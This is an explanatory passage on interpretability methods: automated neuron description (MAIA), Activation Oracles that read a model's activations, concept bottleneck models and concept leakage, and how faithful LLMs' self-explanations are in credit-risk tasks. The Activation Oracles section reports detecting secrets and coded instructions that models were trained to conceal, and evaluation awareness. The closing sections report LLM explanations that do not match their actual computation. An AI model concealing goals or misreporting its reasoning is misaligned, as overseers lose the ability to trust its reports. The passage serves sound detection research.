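To measure accuracy, the researchers built 85 artificial neurons with known behavior from an object detector. Some detected one concept, some detected either of two, and some detected a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Crowd workers chose which of two descriptions was closer to the true label. They preferred MAIA's descriptions 73% of the time over those of MILAN, an earlier system that captions a fixed set of images, and 53% of the time over those of human experts using the same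 tools. But they preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time, and the experts described only a quarter of the neurons, so the results support the claim that MAIA roughly matches experts, but not that it outperforms them.

Another experiment tested whether the descriptions were useful. The team trained a network to recognise four breeds of dog in pictures where each breed usually appeared against a particular background, such as snow or jungle. On new pictures that paired breeds and backgrounds differently, its accuracy was 73.1%. MAIA then examined 50 of the network's neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A simple classifier that used only those 22 reached 83.7%, compared with 70.5% for 22 random neurons and 78.6% for a selection that relied on MILAN. A statistical method did slightly better than MAIA, at 86.5% with 22 neurons,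 but it had access to pictures in which breeds and backgrounds were balanced, which MAIA did not.

This is better evidence than a description score, because wrong descriptions would have led to a worse classifier. MAIA's other experiments mostly show what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the network's output. They also depend on MAIA's tools. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, so MAIA could draw a conclusion from an experiment that had not gone as planned. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs human supervision because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples. To reduce the bias, MAIA can have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier hypotheses.

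The MAIA design has remained in use longer than the model it originally ran on. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can use newer models and reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent, limited to 25 rounds, to label visual concepts.

### Models that read activations directly

GPT-4's prompt about the choir neuron lists words with numbers beside them. A person could read the same list and notice that the high numbers fall on days of the week. The LLM only needs to find a pattern in text, which it can do without further training.

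The activations for a single token are a list of thousands of numbers with no accompanying text. The meaning of each number depends on the network that produced it, so general knowledge of language is little help. An LLM has to be trained to read these lists, which requires correct answers about what they contain. Nobody can look those answers up, so researchers have to ask about something they already know, such as the text that produced the activations. Researchers also often have nothing to compare an answer about one list of activations with, whereas a program can test a neuron's description by checking its predictions on new text.

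Pan and colleagues named this task LatentQA in 2024 and trained a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to a wider range of questions. An Activation Oracle begins as a copy of the explained model. Its prompt contains a question and several placeholder tokens, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's own processing, a program adds one of the explained model's activation lists **v** to the oracle's activations **h** at each placeholder:

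$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The fraction scales **v** to length 1 without changing its direction, and multiplying by the length of **h** makes the added vector as long as **h**. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the explained model's instructions, such as what tone they called for; answering yes-or-no questions about a text; and predicting the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it had received. For an explained model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on one high-end processor. Without this training, copies of the explained models performed close to chance on yes-or-no questions about activations, though Karvonen and colleagues think the format of the questions may partly explain this.

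### What Activation Oracles can recover

An oracle could answer many questions by text inversion, which means reconstructing the original text from the activations and then reading it. Such answers would not show how the explained model processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracle on information that was absent from the text. They fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, then recorded activations on only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to name Maria's favourite food or sport from those activations.

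After full training, oracles for three openly available models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles therefore recovered information that was not in the sentence. But the models themselves answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly, so an oracle would be a poor way to get facts that a model will state.

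The oracle is more useful when a model conceals something. In one set of tests, models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. On models that secretly followed a coded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. Researchers can also question a model without looking inside it, for example by writing "The secret is..." and letting the model continue. The oracle matched or beat the best such method on two of the three kinds of secret.

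A fourth test gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after further training on bad advice. An LLM that used the oracle's answers could usually tell what the advice was about, such as risky investments. It did no better with the oracle than with an earlier technique, but that technique needed about 100 trial runs to tune and the oracle needed none. On all four tests, the oracle matched or beat every other method that used the model's internals, and on three it also matched or beat every method that didn't. Each model tested had a single planted behaviour, so models with many interacting behaviours could be harder to explain.

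### Invented and vague answers

The low scores mean that most of the oracle's answers to some questions were wrong, and readers could not tell this from the wording. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often answers even when it has little basis for an answer, because it was never trained to express uncertainty.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace part of the problem to the training questions taken from LatentQA. Many ask for details of a prompt that the activations probably don't contain. An oracle can do well on these questions only by guessing, so training on them may reward invention. It may also reward answers too vague to be wrong. The team split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote new questions about the second part for the oracle to answer using only activations from the first. They chose questions that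 would be hard to answer from reading the first part but might be answerable from the model's activations.

The new questions and some technical changes raised the overall score on the team's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding unsupported details rose from 68.8% to 84.6% despite an early setback, which the researchers attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. The score for being concrete rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The open-ended answers were graded by LLM judges, which the researchers describe as noisy. The researchers conclude that oracles still hallucinate frequently.

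Asking the same question several times can expose some of the oracle's guesses. On the secret-word task, in a different setup from the earlier one, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each question and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed. The kept answers were right 94.3% of the time but covered only 19.4% of the questions. The filter therefore discarded more than half of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones, and it can't catch an error that the oracle makes consistently.

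Yes-or-no questions have a different weakness, because some oracles answer "No" to all of them. One such oracle was right exactly half the time on a test for flattery, but the probability it gave to "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct. A measure based on those probabilities gave 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a similar precaution when it asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". It presents the two options in both orders and compares the scores the oracle gives each word.

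A wrong "No" can also come from the oracle rather than the explained model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle reports no sign of deception, the explained model may not be deceiving anyone, or the oracle may be unable to recognise deception in the activations.

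Simpler methods are often good enough. The usual standard of comparison is a linear probe, a basic classifier trained on labelled activations to answer one fixed question. Bauer and colleagues consistently failed to beat it with oracles, even those they trained on the specific tasks. In many cases, a person could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning. The researchers recommend oracles for open-ended questions that a probe can't answer, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. On that question, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given the activations for one token and 2.10 when given those for the last 50. The higher score beat that of the explained model when it was asked the same question and given the full text.

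## Supplying concepts for models that are interpretable by design

The methods covered so far explain existing models. An LLM can also help build a new model whose workings people can read, an approach that surveys class as intrinsic interpretability. The usual design is the concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on a list of named concepts, such as "black wings", and predicts the label from those scores alone. Anyone can then see which concepts led to a prediction, provided that each score measures the concept it is named after.

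### Predicting through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the design as two functions:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)=f(g(x))$$

Here *x* is the input, such as a photograph, and *g* is a neural network that gives each concept a score. The function *f* predicts the label from these scores. It is often a single linear layer, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

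Suppose a model has to tell northern cardinals from scarlet tanagers, using three concepts and these invented weights:

| | Red body | Crest on head | Black wings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for one photograph | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Weight for cardinal | +2 | +3 | −2 | |
| Weight for tanager | +2 | −2 | +3 | |
| Contribution to cardinal | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Contribution to tanager | 1.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 | **2.6** |

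The model's answer is "tanager". The red body adds 1.8 to both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice. A birdwatcher who notices that the wings are red but in shadow can change the last score to 0. The totals become 2.4 for the cardinal and 1.4 for the tanager, so the answer changes to "cardinal". Gat and colleagues had an LLM rewrite a review to change one concept, but here a person edits the score inside the model, without needing a new photograph.

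Unlike LIME's coefficients, which are approximations, these contributions are the model's actual calculation. But they cover only *f*, so they don't show how *g* arrived at a score of 0.4 for black wings.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the test birds. A bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% when the researchers trained its two parts together and 24.0% when they trained them separately. When the researchers moved each species to a new kind of background after training, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified 48.2%. On knee x-rays, bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network or slightly better. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced their typical error from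 over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Correcting concepts also helped with the birds, though the experiment made this easy. Koh and colleagues had used majority voting to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so supplying the correct attributes came close to naming the species. They acknowledge that the results are optimistic. The main obstacle to using such models is that someone has to label every concept in every training image.

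### LaBo: GPT-3 writes the concepts

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which removes that work. GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, writes 500 sentences about each class in response to prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". A smaller language model splits these sentences into short phrases. A program then deletes the class name from the phrases, because otherwise the interpretable model could identify a cardinal using a concept like "looks like a cardinal".

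An algorithm then picks up to 50 phrases for each class. From the candidates *S*, it looks for the subset *C* with the highest value of

$$F(C)=\alpha\sum_{c\in C}D(c)+\beta\sum_{s\in S}\max_{c\in C}\,\mathrm{sim}(s,c)$$

*D* is high for a phrase that matches images of only a few classes. It is the sum of *p* log *p* over all classes, where *p* is a class's share of the phrase's total similarity to the training images. With two classes, a phrase that matches both equally gets −0.69, and one with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 gets −0.33. The second sum measures coverage, which is how similar each candidate is to the closest phrase already in the subset. If the subset already contains "red body", adding "bright red feathers" increases coverage only a little. The constants α and β set the balance between the two sums.

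LaBo scores an image against each phrase using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into lists of numbers. The score is higher when the lists for the image and the phrase are more similar. A linear layer learns how much weight to give each phrase for each class, starting with higher weights for the phrases that GPT-3 wrote about that class.

The black-box baseline was a linear probe that classified images directly from CLIP's numbers. These are the average accuracies on 11 datasets, which included birds, aircraft, food and skin tumours:

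| Training images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 63.4% | 68.1% | 72.1% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 85.7% |
| Linear probe | 51.7% | 65.1% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 81.5% | 87.4% |

LaBo's large lead with one image per class is understandable, since it also has GPT-3's descriptions and the probe has only the photograph. The lead disappears at four images per class. With all the data, LaBo is 1.7 points behind, a small loss if its concepts really explain its predictions. On the birds alone, the gap is 3.7 points (71.8% against 75.5%).

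The choice of concepts also matters less with more training data. Picking phrases at random from GPT-3's candidates lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with one training image per class, but by less than one point with all the images. With 50 phrases for each of 200 species, a model has 10,000 concepts, far more than anyone is likely to read.

### Aug-imodels: an LLM that is absent at prediction time

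LaBo needs CLIP for every new image. *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model only while fitting a text classifier, so the finished classifier runs without one. These classifiers, called Aug-imodels, come in two kinds.

Aug-Linear gives every word or short phrase a fixed coefficient and adds up the coefficients of those in the text. Ordinary linear models do the same, but they learn little about phrases that are rare in the training data and nothing about phrases that are missing from it. Aug-Linear has a language model turn each phrase *p* into a list of numbers φ(*p*), and learns one set of weights *w* for all of them:

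$$\text{coefficient}(p)=w^{\top}\phi(p)$$

Once a program has stored the coefficients in a dictionary, the language model is no longer needed. In an invented example, the coefficients are −0.4 for "not", −1.2 for "bad" and +2.1 for "not bad", so a review that says only "not bad" scores +0.5, the sum of all three.

Aug-Tree builds a decision tree that checks whether a text contains certain phrases. An ordinary algorithm picks the most useful phrase for a branch, such as "not good", and GPT-3 then suggests similar ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022), the prompt asks for 100 phrases. A program tries them in turn and rejects any that make the branch worse at separating the classes. People gave the added phrases between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5 for how well they matched the originals, compared with 1.3 for random pairings.

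Aug-Linear was the more accurate of the two. For its phrase encodings, Singh and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018:

| Test accuracy | Financial news | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Film reviews (SST2) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 84.9% | 75.9% | 83.4% | 89.2% |
| Aug-Linear | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| BERT, further trained on the task | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

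Aug-Linear recovers about half of the difference on average, but almost none of it on the tweets. Part of this gain comes from the black box it would replace, because the encodings came from the same further-trained BERT, and encodings from an untrained copy worked considerably less well. A user can also combine the two models. When Aug-Linear handled the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT handled the rest, accuracy fell by only about half a point.

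The coefficients agreed fairly well with people's ratings of how positive each phrase was (a correlation of 0.63, against 0.39 for an ordinary linear model). For three-word phrases absent from Aug-Linear's training, the correlation was 0.71. A reader can't tell why BERT's encoding gave a phrase its coefficient, but can be certain that the phrase is in the text. With LaBo, a reader can't be certain that a concept is present in the input, because the concept scores come from another neural network.

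### Random words in place of descriptions

Yang and colleagues asked crowd workers about LaBo's most heavily weighted concepts. On average, the workers judged that a concept applied to 24.0% of the photographs of its class and to 14.1% of the ten photographs that CLIP had scored highest for it. These low figures are partly due to blurry images in two of the datasets, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, LaBo's concepts did better than concepts taken from Wikipedia. LaBo's selection algorithm made CLIP's scores less trustworthy, since the figure for the top ten photographs was 22.5% rather than 14.1% when concepts were chosen at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm favours specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to recognise.

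Some concepts described things that a photograph cannot show. One of the top three for the Arctic tern was that it "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", and one for the Barberton daisy was that it was named after a city. CLIP still scores such phrases. It may have learned from captions that they go with a particular species, in which case the concept is little more than another name for the class.

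Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the meaning of LLM-written descriptions matters at all. They studied a simpler method without a bottleneck or any training. It compares an image with several texts per class, such as "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", and averages the similarities. They replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words and characters, giving texts like "a waffle, which has foot loud". These are the average accuracies on eight datasets:

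| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| The same random selection of GPT-3's descriptions for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |
| A broad category, such as "food" | 58.96% |

Random text worked as well as the descriptions. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, because several variations on a class name give CLIP a steadier estimate of what the name means. But the meaning of the added text still matters somewhat, since descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy below that of the class name alone. Specifying that "boxer" is a dog breed and not an athlete also helped more than any list of details. Combining random text, descriptions and categories gave the highest accuracy, 60.21%.

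In this experiment, the class name stayed in every text and accounted for most of the accuracy, so the result can't show that LaBo's concepts are uninformative. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) tested this more directly by using random words as the concepts themselves. On the bird photographs, 512 random phrases gave the same accuracy as 512 attributes written by GPT-3. With only 64 of each, the random phrases did far worse.

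Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, explain why the number matters. Imagine that CLIP described each image with only two numbers, *u* and *v*, and that two meaningless concepts scored it as *a* = *u* + 2*v* and *b* = 3*u* − *v*. A linear layer could recover the originals, since *u* = (*a* + 2*b*)/7 and *v* = (3*a* − *b*)/7. It could therefore copy any linear classifier of the image, whatever names the two concepts had. For *k* random concepts and *d* numbers per image, they prove that the expected squared error of the best copy is at most

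$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & k<d\\[4pt] 0 & k\ge d\end{cases}$$

where *w* holds the original classifier's weights and λ is the largest variance of the image data in any direction. If *d* is 512, the limit falls to zero at 512 random concepts, but at 64 it is still 87.5% of its starting value. The proof doesn't cover LaBo exactly, because it assumes that the final weights can take any value and LaBo's can't be negative. Still, it means that high accuracy with thousands of concepts is no evidence that their names are right.

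### Concept leakage

Even a concept with a sensible name and mostly correct scores can carry information that doesn't belong to it, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a model has only the concept "red body" and has to separate equal numbers of cardinals and tanagers, all red. The true value is 1 for every bird, so the model should do no better than guessing. But if *g* scores every cardinal 0.95 and every tanager 0.85, *f* can separate them perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.9. Both scores round to 1, so a reader would see nothing wrong.

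*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores *ĉ* give about the label *y* beyond what the yes-or-no concepts *c* give:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat c,c)$$

*H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the example, it is 1 bit when only the true concept is known and 0 when the score is also known, so the leakage is 1 bit. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures leakage by how much the accuracy exceeds the best achievable with the true concepts. In the example, the excess is 50 percentage points.

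Leakage undermines the main benefit of the design, that people can correct the model. If a birdwatcher sets "red body" to its true value of 1 for every bird, the model will classify them all as cardinals, and its accuracy will fall from 100% to 50%. Koh and colleagues saw a mild case of this in an x-ray model they trained with too little emphasis on getting the concepts right. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its errors.

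The obvious remedy is to round each score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the label. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores, but with rounded ones it was close to 50%, as it should have been. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) can avoid graded scores for text by using yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?"

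Rounding does not completely solve the problem, because *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about images of handwritten digits. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own.

Another response is to let the model explicitly use information beyond the named concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes models that do this through additional unnamed concepts or a direct path from the image to the label. This can raise accuracy but weaken the explanation. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier bottleneck model classified 56.0% of images correctly on a 100-class dataset using named concepts alone, and 69.9% with a direct path. LaBo reached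 69.1% without a direct path.

### Checking concepts against the image

VLG-CBM checks the LLM's concepts before training on them. An object detector that accepts written descriptions searches the training images for each concept and draws a box around anything it finds. VLG-CBM discards concepts the detector never finds, which should remove ones like "loud music" that an earlier system used for images. The boxes provide the labels for training *g*. The final layer gives most concepts a weight of zero, so each class depends on only a few.

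Srivastava and colleagues compared methods using the same number of concepts per class, because they had proved that accuracy is meaningless when the number of concepts is unlimited. With about five concepts per class, VLG-CBM's accuracy was between 4.27% and 51.09% higher than earlier methods', depending on the dataset and the method compared. The wide range suggests that some earlier methods depended heavily on having many concepts.

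One weakness of this procedure is that the detector searches each image only for the concepts the LLM proposed for that image's class. If the LLM listed black wings for tanagers but not for crows, every crow would count as lacking them, and *g* would learn a score for black wings that partly reflects whether the bird is a tanager. Searching every image for every concept would avoid this but take much longer.

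More recent work focuses on measuring leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the label and compares how well a simple classifier predicts the label from their true values and from the model's scores. Better predictions from the scores indicate leakage. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate leakage using information theory, but they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

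*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two published measures for four designs. Task leakage is the extra information that a concept's score gives about the label, compared with its true value, and inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two scores give about each other:

| Design | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
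| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Concept embeddings represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score. Their higher leakage fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that such richer representations tend to worsen leakage. The figures come from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable. The energy-based model's near-zero score is the most misleading result. The model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so there is no leakage to measure, but the concepts also don't explain the prediction.

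*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduces leakage and tests the result. Early in training, the model's scores for the concept "athletic performance" varied with the class it was about to predict. A penalty for task leakage reduced this variation and also substantially reduced inter-concept leakage, which it did not target. The researchers then replaced the scores with the true values, as the birdwatcher did, and found that leakage was linked to how well the models responded. This test can expose both kinds of failure, because correcting the concepts may worsen a model that relies on leaked information and won't change one that ignores its concepts.

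## Language models explaining their own predictions

A concept bottleneck model shows at least the last step of its calculation. An LLM that classifies loan applications shows none of it, but it can write a self-explanation, which is an answer to someone who asks why it gave a particular score. A self-explanation doesn't require SHAP software, altered copies or a second model, so a bank could offer one with every decision, but it comes without separate evidence that it is true.

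Programs that explain themselves are older than LLMs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of MYCIN, a rule-based medical program from the 1970s with its own explanation system. MYCIN could list the rules it had applied, but an LLM keeps no such list. It writes an explanation as it writes any other text, one likely word after another. If an LLM refuses someone a loan, for example, it may give a plausible reason for banks to refuse people that doesn't match the calculation behind that refusal.

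### Three LLMs and LightGBM on the same loans

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared LLMs' self-explanations with SHAP values computed on the same LLMs' predictions. They used data on about 396,000 loans that the lending platform LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2016, each marked as repaid or in default. They removed five fields, including the borrower's address and the date of the loan, partly so that the LLMs couldn't draw on outside knowledge about places or economic conditions. That left 21 features.

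Three small, openly available LLMs received each loan application as a list of feature names and values. They returned a probability that the borrower would repay and a short explanation. None of them had examples or training for the task. For comparison, the researchers trained LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, on 80% of the loans.

The table gives each model's ROC-AUC on the remaining loans. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen repaid loan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulted one, so guessing gives 0.5. The other rows show how much five of the features influenced each model's predictions, according to SHAP.

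| | LightGBM | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Importance of grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Importance of sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Importance of annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Importance of interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Importance of loan term | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

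LightGBM was the most accurate model, and combining it with Gemma lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.70. All four models depended heavily on a risk rating that the application already contained. The LLMs relied most on the loan's grade, which runs from A to G, and LightGBM relied most on the sub-grade, which divides each letter into five. This difference is smaller than it looks because the sub-grade includes the grade.

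The LLMs and LightGBM disagreed more seriously about the interest rate. A higher rate lowered the LLMs' estimates of repayment, which fits the common-sense idea that lenders charge risky borrowers more, but it raised LightGBM's estimate. LightGBM had learned from the data, where the sub-grade may already account for most of the risk that a high rate signals.

AlMarri and colleagues collected self-explanations about features by asking each LLM whether a single named feature would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. They compared the answers with SHAP for only two features, the sub-grade and the debt-to-income ratio. Five of the six answers agreed with the SHAP values. The exception was Gemma's answer that a higher debt-to-income ratio would have a negative effect, although high ratios had raised its own estimates. The researchers write in the abstract that self-explanations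 "often fail to align" with SHAP, but in the results section they write that the two often do align. Six comparisons are too few to establish which statement is right.

The prompt also included no applicant or prediction, so an LLM could answer it from general knowledge about lending. The short explanations given with each probability are closer to what a refused applicant would receive, but the paper reports no agreement figures for them.

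### Stated and measured effects in three financial tasks

A follow-up, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), reports the missing agreement rate. It tested four LLMs on the loan data, the bankruptcy of Polish companies and whether finance workers in Hong Kong would fail to renew their licences. The researchers again asked about one feature at a time, this time for 47 numerical features. They correlated each feature's values with its SHAP values over 250 cases. A correlation above 0.1 counted as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral. Guessing among the three labels at random would be right 33% of the time.

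| LLM | Bankruptcy | Loan repayment | Licence expiry | Average | Average when not asked for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.0% | 66.7% | 40.0% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0% | 58.3% | 53.3% | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.0% |

Gemma did clearly better than chance, but Qwen did not. Asking for a brief reason raised every LLM's average, though it lowered agreement in four of the twelve LLM-task combinations. The loan data has only 12 numerical features, so a single answer changes the score by more than eight percentage points.

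Some of the disagreement may come from the method. A correlation doesn't measure the size of a feature's effect, so a feature that barely changed the LLM's output counted as much as the most important one. With 250 cases, roughly one in nine features with no real trend would pass the 0.1 threshold by chance. On the licence data, two of the LLMs ranked cases slightly worse than random guessing, so it isn't clear that there was much decision-making to explain.

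The errors also affected important features. On the bankruptcy data, Qwen and Mistral each reported a positive effect for the feature that most influenced their predictions, while the SHAP values showed a strongly negative one. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that words in the feature names, such as "cash" and "profit", shaped the answers more than the LLM's actual use of the data did. They propose replacing the names with codes, as Kroeger and colleagues did.

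Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompt. The "positive" class in this task was bankruptcy. An LLM that called high profits "positive" might have meant that they were good for the company, but the scoring would have counted this as a claim that profits make bankruptcy more likely. On the loan data, where the positive class was repayment, the two meanings agree, and three of the four LLMs scored 58% or more.

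The follow-up also weakens the impression that LLMs and LightGBM use the loan data in similar ways. Rank correlations between their full lists of features ranged from 0 to 0.28, where 1 means the same order. The overlap in the earlier study was mostly among the top-ranked features.

### Random variation and the Shapley guarantees

Both studies treat SHAP as the standard that self-explanations should meet. But an LLM, unlike LightGBM, may give the same application different scores on different runs, because it usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out how this randomness affects the guarantees behind Shapley values.

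The guarantee it breaks is the one that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and Naudot and colleagues call efficiency, that the attributions add up to the change in the prediction. Suppose that an LLM scores the invented loan applicant and normally gives the same scores as the bank's model. The calculation uses the copy with only a poor credit history twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two uses cancel out. If the LLM returns 0.40 for that copy the first time and 0.47 the second, they no longer do:

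| Score for the copy with only a poor credit history | Income | Credit history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 both times | −0.175 | −0.225 | −0.400 |
| 0.40, then 0.47 | −0.210 | −0.225 | −0.435 |
| 0.47, stored and used both times | −0.210 | −0.190 | −0.400 |

The last row shows the remedy that Naudot and colleagues analyse, storing the LLM's first output for each group of features and reusing it. This makes the sum correct again and reduces the number of LLM calls for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But in this example, the stored score happened to be high, and income now appears to matter more than credit history. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing outputs can make an LLM look less random than it is in use. Averaging several calls for each group makes the values steadier but does not fully restore the guarantee.

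Two other guarantees apply only conditionally. A feature gets an attribution of zero if adding it never changes the measured output, and two features get equal attributions if their measured effects are always equal. With random outputs, neither condition is likely to hold exactly, so a feature that the LLM ignores will usually receive a small nonzero attribution.

Naudot and colleagues illustrated the analysis with one small experiment, in which GPT-4.1 mini named a likely disease from a list of symptoms. The attributions based on stored outputs were closer to the standard attributions than those from two shortcuts that use less computation. The standard attributions also came from random outputs, so the comparison measures consistency more than accuracy.

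Sampling adds further error to the SHAP values in the two financial studies. Exact values for 21 features would require evaluating more than two million feature groups, so AlMarri and colleagues sampled four random orderings of the features and used five reference records. This still took an estimated 440 LLM calls per loan. A mismatch on a feature with tiny SHAP values is therefore weak evidence against a self-explanation, though a strong trend in the opposite direction, like the ones in the bankruptcy data, is much harder to attribute to noise.

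### Counterfactuals from the model that made the decision

Counterfactuals offer a more direct test because they don't require anyone to work out how much each feature contributed to a prediction. An LLM that has rejected an application can propose a change that would have led it to approve, and a researcher can submit the changed application to check whether the LLM approves it.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this with seven LLMs on six kinds of text. They told the LLM which new answer to aim for, then showed it the text it had written in a new conversation. These are the percentages of all cases in which four of the LLMs gave the intended answer:

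| LLM | Decisions about people | Income | Financial tweets | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 67% | 88% | 94% | 87% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 100% | 75% | 99% | 23% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84% | 53% | 82% | 98% | 84% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 84% | 34% | 77% | 92% | 72% | 3% |

In one of the maths problems, a box starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles. A Llama model correctly answered 16. Asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model raised the starting weight to 3 pounds, which makes the right answer 22. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have made it 25. When given the new problem, the model answered 26. Failures like this reflect the model's arithmetic as much as its ability to explain itself, so the other columns are better evidence of self-explanation.

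The test needs a new conversation. When the earlier exchange stayed in the prompt, Gemma's success rate on the maths problems rose from 6% to 85%, presumably because the prompt showed which answer it was supposed to give. A user who checks a self-explanation by asking a follow-up question in the same chat could be misled for the same reason.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 70-billion-parameter one on all six kinds of text, although Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller LLMs tended to do better. The other two model families show no consistent pattern.

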